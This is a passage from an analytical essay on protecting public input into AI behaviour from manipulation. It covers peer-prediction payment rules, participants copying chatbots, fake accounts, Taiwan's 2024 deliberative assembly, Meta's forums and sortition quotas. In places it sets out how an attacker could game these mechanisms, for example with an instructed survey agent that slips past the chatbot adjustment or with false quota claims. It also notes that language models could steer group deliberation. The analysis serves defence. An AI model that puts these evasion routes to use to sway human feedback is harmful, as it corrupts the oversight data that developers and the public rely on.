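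The truth serum may have a better record largely because participants trusted it. Gao and colleagues showed players the full payment table and let them learn from the same partners. Weaver and Prelec told most participants that honest people score higher but didn't give them the formula, and they warn that explaining the details could encourage gaming. They also ran a version with no explanation, in which 27 people saw only what each answer paid. These people claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, so people can learn to be honest from payments alone. However, the scores were based on the answers of earlier participants, who had mostly told the truth, and the 27 people could not change those scores.

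A survey farm can read the formula, and its accounts can change the scores. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, many people lied in the group that earned 10 cents for each item claimed and had no truth-serum payments. In that group, claiming an invented item scored +0.23 on average and denying it scored +0.08. The formula would have rewarded their exaggeration, even though nobody in the group was trying to manipulate the scores.

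### When participants copy the same chatbot

People who let the same chatbot model answer for them will tend to give the same answers, which vary from question to question, without having to agree on a secret code. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that this can defeat correlated agreement. In one set of ratings, GPT-4's answers were more closely related to a human expert's than two human experts' answers were to each other, so a participant who copied GPT-4 could have earned more than an honest expert.

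In their solution, the organiser first asks a chatbot the same questions. As before, two people gain a point for agreeing on a question and lose one for agreeing across two different questions. But the organiser now compares only questions to which the chatbot gave the same answer. Two people who copied it exactly would agree just as often across questions as on the same one, so they would score zero. People earn money only for agreement that the chatbot's answers can't explain.

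Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this on 10,461 comparisons of two AI answers, rated by people from Prolific. The ratings resemble those in OpenAI's collective alignment study. The researchers replaced up to 20% of the raters with simulated people who copied GPT-4, and added others who clicked at random or nearly always gave the most common rating. The table shows how often an original rater scored higher than a simulated cheater, where guessing would give 50%. Nine in ten of the simulated crowds exceeded the figure in the last column.

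| Method | Average | Exceeded in nine of ten crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 65% | 40% |
| Correlated agreement | 70% | 43% |
| Correlated agreement, adjusted for the chatbot | 85% | 77% |

The adjustment makes a large difference here, but it made much less difference for labels of hateful, offensive and toxic comments, where ordinary correlated agreement reached 84% to 92% and the adjusted method 85% to 94%. Unlike software that looks for AI-written text, the method works on ratings and multiple-choice answers.

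At 85%, a cheater outranks an honest person in about one of seven comparisons. That is good enough to estimate whether a dataset has a problem, but not to deny someone payment. If only about 1% of submissions involve ChatGPT, as Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific, most people with low scores would be honest.

The organiser also has to pick the same chatbot as the cheaters. When the simulated cheaters used a different one, the adjustment often left much of their agreement in place. The five models in the tests are now old, and newer ones may imitate human disagreement better. The method does not reliably catch someone who forms an opinion first and then blends it with the chatbot's.

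An attacker who wants to sway the outcome could exploit the same gap. Westwood's survey agent changed its answers about China after a one-line instruction. If 30 accounts used an agent with such an instruction, the organiser's copy of the agent, without the instruction, would give different answers on that subject. The method would then treat the accounts' agreement as something only humans could have produced, and reward it.

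AI developers could use a payment rule that makes people rate chatbot answers carefully. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose one for people who choose between pairs of answers. It is meant to reward effort and honesty and to prevent people from settling on uninformative answers. They say they "hope to prove" that it has the properties they want, so an organiser should not rely on it yet. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply peer prediction to language models, rewarding honest and informative answers when nobody can reliably supply correct ones. Fake accounts are less of a concern there, because the developer decides which models take part.

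### What an honest value judgement is

Most of these methods were developed for questions about facts, such as whether a restaurant was noisy, where two diners agree because the restaurant was noisy. Two people who both want chatbots to be blunt about conspiracy theories may have only that preference in common. A value judgement can be truthful only in the sense that it matches what the person thinks.

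Weaver and Prelec count an answer as untruthful if it is a deliberate lie, if it is careless, or if social pressure or habit has biased it without the person noticing. Payment can discourage lying and carelessness, but they doubt that even large rewards would correct every unconscious bias. A person who answers "Family Values" out of loyalty to a political camp may be entirely sincere, and no payment formula would show that the answer was a slogan.

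Methods that compare answers across questions have a particular problem when there is no underlying fact. Suppose 80% of people prefer A on half the questions and 80% prefer B on the other half, and everyone knows which answer is more popular on each question. Under the Dasgupta and Ghosh method, honest people would average 0.18 per question. Someone who ignored their own opinion and always gave the popular answer would average 0.30, and someone who sincerely held the minority view every time would average −0.30.

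The organiser could compare only questions with the same split of opinion. The conformist would then score zero, but so would everyone else. In this example, honest participants agreed more often than chance only because the split of opinion varied between questions. Similarly, the adjustment for chatbot answers would give a score of zero to someone who sincerely agreed with the chatbot on every question, just as it would to someone who copied it.

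The truth serum treats people with minority views better because it compares an answer's popularity with the popularity people predicted. If 10% of people hold a view and the average prediction was 5%, those who report it score +0.69. If 5% hold it and the average prediction was 10%, they score −0.69. Weaver and Prelec use the SAT, the American college admissions test, to explain how one formula can reward honesty when people's honest answers differ. Two students who reach different answers can't both be right, but each does best by giving the answer they believe. Likewise, they argue, everyone taking the survey has reason to expect their real opinion to score best, and a low score does not mean that someone lied.

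By this reasoning, the formula does not force people to conform, but the reasoning depends on how much participants know. If a religious group makes up 2% of the public but people typically guess 10%, a member who knows both figures can expect a score of −1.61 for an answer that only the group gives and +0.09 for the majority's answer. That person would earn more by hiding their view. Members of groups that often read about their own size might well be in this position.

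The SAT comparison also leaves open whether the unequal payments are fair, because a person with an unexpectedly rare value hasn't made a mistake in the way a student with a wrong answer has. Weaver and Prelec suggest using the scores to choose careful respondents for future studies. In a survey of values, that could gradually remove people whose opinions are rarer than others expect. An organiser could avoid this by paying a flat fee for most of the work, adding a small bonus for the score, and never using the score to decide whose answers count.

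### Participants who care about the result

Peer prediction assumes that people care only about the payment. Shnayder and colleagues state this assumption and exclude, for example, a diner who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more customers. Wüthrich and colleagues were not aware of any peer-prediction model that handles participants with a stake in the decision. Their own results on bribery don't cover this case, because they require an event that the organiser can later observe.

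For an attacker who wants a particular outcome, a peer-prediction bonus therefore only raises or lowers the cost of the attack. A company that would gain $100,000 from option B would not change its 30 fake votes to save a few dollars on each. In the truth-serum example, the votes it wanted to cast also paid the most, so the bonus gave it no reason to change them.

Economists have a separate set of tools for dealing with participants who want to influence the result. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules for combining preferences about AI under which nobody can gain by misreporting. One is random dictatorship, which follows the choice of one randomly picked participant. But a farm with 30 of 100 accounts still has a 30% chance of deciding the outcome.

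*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) adapts a method from auctions to the feedback used to train language models. Such auctions charge people for the harm that their participation does to everyone else. Someone with one account then does best by answering honestly, but someone who uses several accounts can avoid the charge. Suppose B wins the earlier vote by 58 to 42 and all the participants care equally about the result. Removing any one of the 30 fake accounts would still leave B ahead by 57 to 42, so no single account changed the result and none would have to pay, even though the 30 together reversed it.

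## Sortition, or choosing participants by lot

Most of the methods described so far let people volunteer, so an attacker can choose how many accounts to enter. Sortition prevents this because the organiser invites only people drawn at random from an existing population list, which does not include new accounts. In Douceur's terms, whoever keeps the list is the trusted agency. But the lot determines only who is invited, so organised groups can still gain seats if most other people decline.

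### Taiwan's 2024 assembly

In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry asked members of the public how large online platforms should use AI to deal with false content, such as faked celebrities in fraudulent advertisements. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the organisers sent 200,000 text messages and received 1,760 valid replies. From these they drew a sample that matched the population by gender, age and place of residence. On 23 March, 447 people spent an afternoon talking online in 44 small groups. Liu (2024) reports in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* that 436 of them stayed throughout and completed surveys before and after.

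Liu reports that the organisers generated the phone numbers at random. A lot based on phone numbers is weaker than one based on a population register, because one person can have several numbers. But extra numbers give only a small advantage. If 30 million numbers were in use, someone with 1,000 of them would expect about seven invitations.

The sign-up form was a bigger weakness, because someone who never received a text message could have found it. A volunteer at Cofacts, a Taiwanese service that checks suspicious messages, judged the invitation probably genuine, partly because a public page on the ministry's website led to the same form. The organisers also sent the survey link to digital and media companies and shared it on social networks, to recruit about 50 industry professionals for separate discussion groups. The ministry's account of the recruitment mentions no check of replies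 against the numbers it had texted, no identity check and no payment.

Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, calls the method a "lottocracy" and compares the participants to jurors. That describes the people who received text messages but not the industry professionals, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs also counts experts and scholars among the 450 people it invited. The assembly was therefore not a pure lottery, although nothing suggests that anyone abused the open link.

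Fewer than 1% of the text messages produced a valid reply, and the people who came were unusual in some ways. About 35% had a postgraduate education. The organisers wanted about 54% of participants to be people who used a computer or the internet at work, but 93% were. They weighted the results by gender, age and region, which would not have corrected this imbalance.

### The result and the law that followed

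After the discussions, 85.3% of participants agreed that platforms should bear the primary responsibility for reliable information, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. If everyone answered both questions, at least 71.5% agreed with both statements. Some may have wanted shared responsibility, while others may have tended to agree with any statement. Opinion changed most on whether platforms should have to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content, with support falling from about 83% to 56%.

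In April, Tang presented the conclusions to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*. Tang later said the main recommendation was a digital signature on social media advertisements to show who paid for them. In another account, Tang said that more than 85% of participants were happy with the policy package, that the rest could live with it, and that the package became law two months later.

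The legislature passed the anti-fraud bill on 12 July, nearly four months after the assembly, according to Taiwan Today. It took effect on 31 July (Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024)). Platforms must verify the identities of advertisers and sponsors and disclose who published an advertisement, according to the law firm Lee and Li. Breaking the rules can cost up to NT$100 million.

The assembly may have influenced the law, but the government was moving toward such a law anyway. Within four weeks of the assembly, Tang told the companies that the ministry had just become the regulator of large advertising platforms. According to the ministry's report, the assembly's results matched a draft that the cabinet had recently proposed.

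Fake celebrity advertisements fell from more than 30,000 a week in May 2024 to fewer than 1,000 a week one year later, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The ministry credited AI scanning, so the fall can't be attributed solely to the law, let alone to the assembly. Platforms did not always comply. The ministry fined Meta NT$1 million in May 2025 and then NT$15 million, or about US$500,000, for failing to disclose who had paid for advertisements, according to a later report in the Taipei Times (2025).

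### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has used similar discussions to get public input on its own products. It began with a pilot on climate misinformation in 2022 and later worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that the polling company YouGov recruited these participants from its opt-in panels.

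| | Taiwan, 2024 | Meta, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200,000 phone numbers | 16,344 panel members who completed a survey |
| People who offered to take part | 1,760 | 5,476 |
| People who took part | 447 | 1,545 |
| How an attacker could get more chances | more phone numbers, or the open link | more panel accounts |

The share of people interested in taking part was far higher in Meta's forum, at 34%, but this excludes everyone who had never joined a panel or ignored the survey. The organisers randomly assigned interested people to the forum or to a control group that only answered surveys. This helps show whether the discussions changed opinions, but it can't remove fake accounts already on the panel.

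In the United States, a third of those surveyed were interested and 41% of those invited took part. If one attacker had controlled 1% of the panel's accounts and accepted every invitation, the attacker would have expected to get about 7% of the places, or 27 of 393. But participants talked by video over a weekend, so the attacker would have needed 27 people to attend, which is much harder than filling in 27 forms. Software that swaps faces in live video has weakened this check since 2023.

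Chang and colleagues mention no payment when describing recruitment, so the forum offers no evidence about how money affects attendance. Another Meta forum, in October 2024, involved nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). In November 2025, Stanford brought in five more companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, for a discussion of AI agents among 503 people in the United States and India. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes the samples as nationally representative.

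### How payment can dilute an organised group

Suppose a population of a million includes a group of 1,000 people who have agreed to push for looser rules on chatbots. The organiser invites 10,000 people at random, about ten of them from the group, and fills 100 seats by lot from those who accept. If everyone accepted, the group would get 0.1 seats on average. If all ten members accept but only 4% of the others do, there are about 410 volunteers and the group gets an average of 2.4 seats. If payment raises acceptance among the others to 20%, the group's average falls to 0.5.

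In general, if a group makes up a share g of the population, all its members accept and a share q of everyone else accepts, its expected share of the seats is

g / (g + (1 − g)q).

The table applies this to several acceptance rates.

| Acceptance among everyone else | Seats the group of 1,000 expects | Members needed to expect half the seats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88%, Taiwan's reply rate | 10.2 | 8,700 |
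| 4% | 2.4 | 38,500 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 47,600 |
| 7.5% | 1.3 | 69,800 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 167,000 |

The rise in acceptance from 4% to 20% is optimistic. The two sets of pooled trials in the first section suggest that payment would raise acceptance only to between 5% and 7.5%, which would cut the group's expected seats from 2.4 to between 1.3 and 2.0.

Those trials mostly concerned questionnaires, and an assembly takes far more time. A $5 gift card might persuade someone to fill in a form but not to give up a Saturday. A larger payment could matter more for an assembly, especially to people who would lose wages or have to pay for childcare. In the Instagram experiment with young Americans, payment had a much larger effect than in the pooled trials, but the researchers advertised for participants instead of drawing names from a list.

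Payment probably also changes who volunteers. People who care strongly about AI may take part unpaid, so money mainly adds people who are less interested in the subject. People who come only for the money are a warning sign in an open survey, but in an assembly drawn by lot they may make the panel more representative if they take part seriously. Each person can collect the payment only once, and someone who says nothing in a group of ten is easy to notice.

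All this depends on a sound list. Suppose an attacker adds 10,000 false entries to the list of a million and accepts every invitation they receive. If 4% of real people accept, the attacker can expect 20 of the 100 seats. Paying participants enough to raise real acceptance to 20% cuts this to about five, but the organiser then pays the attacker for each of those seats. False entries would be hard to add to a government population register, but perhaps not to a customer database.

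Paying participants can offset part of its own cost, because organisers need fewer invitations when more people accept. If each invitation costs $1 and the organiser wants 400 volunteers for 100 seats, it needs 10,000 invitations at 4% acceptance but about 5,300 at 7.5%, which saves $47 per seat. A weekend assembly would probably have to pay each participant more than that, and postage is rarely the largest expense. Goldberg and colleagues report that the main cost of online dialogue tools is usually staff time and expertise, including the work of recruiting participants. Software that runs the discussions can therefore lower the cost per participant, but someone still has to recruit them and prepare the material.

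### Lying about one's traits to get a seat

A simple lot among volunteers would reproduce any imbalance among them. Organisers therefore usually set quotas, such as a minimum number of seats for people without a degree. Suppose 50 of 100 seats are for people without a degree, but only 80 of the 400 volunteers lack one. Each of those 80 has a 62.5% chance of a seat, compared with 15.6% for each graduate. A graduate who claims to have no degree roughly quadruples their chance.

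Many different panels may satisfy a set of quotas, so an algorithm has to set the probability of choosing each one. In 2021, Bailey Flanigan and colleagues proposed a method called leximin, which aims to give every volunteer a reasonable chance of selection. It makes the lowest chance among volunteers as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on, but it can reward volunteers for lying.

For example, the quotas for a two-seat panel might require exactly one young person and exactly one person from a rural area. The volunteers are 10 young city dwellers, 10 older rural people and 300 older city dwellers. The panel must pair a young city dweller with an older rural person, so the 300 older city dwellers have no chance. If one of them falsely claims to be young and rural, the other 299 can get a seat, but only alongside the liar. Leximin then puts the liar on the panel 97% of the time,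 because this gives the other 299 the same chance of a seat as the 20 honest volunteers who are young or rural.

*Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) summarises a 2024 result by Flanigan, Liang, Procaccia and Wang, who showed that such lies can raise a person's chance of selection by almost 100 percentage points, even in a large pool. They also studied rules that keep everyone's chance close to the average. If the panel has k seats, there are n volunteers and person i has a selection chance of πᵢ, such a rule minimises

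(Σ |πᵢ − k/n|ᵖ)^(1/p).

A larger p puts more weight on the people whose chances are furthest from the average. Under certain assumptions about the pool, Flanigan and colleagues proved that the most a liar can gain is at most a constant times

1 / n^(1 − 1/p).

When p is 2, the bound is proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of volunteers halves it. As p grows, the bound comes closer to shrinking in proportion to 1/n, where quadrupling the number of volunteers cuts it to a quarter. No rule can achieve a faster rate. The average chance of selection, k/n, also falls in proportion to 1/n, so at this rate the gain from lying never exceeds a fixed multiple of that chance.

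The table shows the liar's chance in the two-seat example under leximin and the rule for infinite p, which minimises the largest gap from the average. The larger pool has ten times as many volunteers of each kind, but still only one liar.

| Rule | 320 volunteers | 3,200 volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 97% | 97% |
| Smallest possible largest gap | 9% | 1% |

The second rule often leaves many honest volunteers with no chance of selection. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) proposes a compromise meant to avoid both very low and very high chances. *Maximally Random Sortition* proposes another, called Maxentropy, which makes the choice among permitted panels as random as possible. Maxentropy achieves the best rate under assumptions equivalent to those in the 2024 work. These guarantees describe what happens as the pool grows, so a small pool may remain vulnerable.

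An organiser can also prevent lies about age and address by taking them from a population register, which usually records both, instead of asking participants. Randomly generated phone numbers come with no such information, so Taiwan's organisers had to rely on what people reported. Political views and attitudes to AI are much harder to check. A quota for people who distrust AI would help balance a panel, but it would also give an AI company's supporters a reason to pretend they distrust AI.

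### Influence after the draw

Choosing members by lot stops attackers from knowing in advance whom to bribe, but once a small panel is drawn, they need to bribe only a few people. If 55 of 100 members support a proposal, persuading six to switch is enough to defeat it. At $1,000 each, that would cost $6,000, a small sum for a company facing an expensive rule. Organisers can make this harder by keeping names private until the end, holding a secret ballot and leaving little time between the draw and the vote. Taiwan's single afternoon gave lobbyists much less time than an assembly that meets every month.

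Members of an organised group can also persuade others without paying them. If the 2.4 members expected to be chosen sit in different discussion groups of ten, they can speak directly to about 22 other participants. This is legitimate if they argue openly, but it gives the organised group more influence than its 2.4 votes alone.

The briefing material reaches every participant, so whoever writes it has far more influence than a few participants do. In Taiwan, the project team drafted the material and seven experts advised on it. For Meta's 2023 forum, an advisory committee checked the material and Meta chose the four countries. The 27-point fall in support for disclosing algorithms may reflect a better understanding of the risks, or one-sided arguments from the experts or other participants. Publishing the material and the transcripts would let outsiders judge which explanation is more likely.

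Taiwan's assembly and Meta's forum used Stanford's online platform, which runs small groups without a human chair. It manages the queue of speakers, prompts quiet people to talk and intervenes when someone is rude. Having no chair removes the risk that one will steer a group, but a badly designed rule in the software would affect every group.

Language models can also help participants reach agreement. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, describes an experiment in which models wrote statements intended to win broad support from a group. Participants preferred these to statements written by people, and the process helped them converge on one side of an argument. This could save time in an assembly, but a model with a consistent leaning could move every group in the same direction. An AI developer that asks the public how its chatbot should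 behave should therefore not use the same chatbot to summarise the answers.
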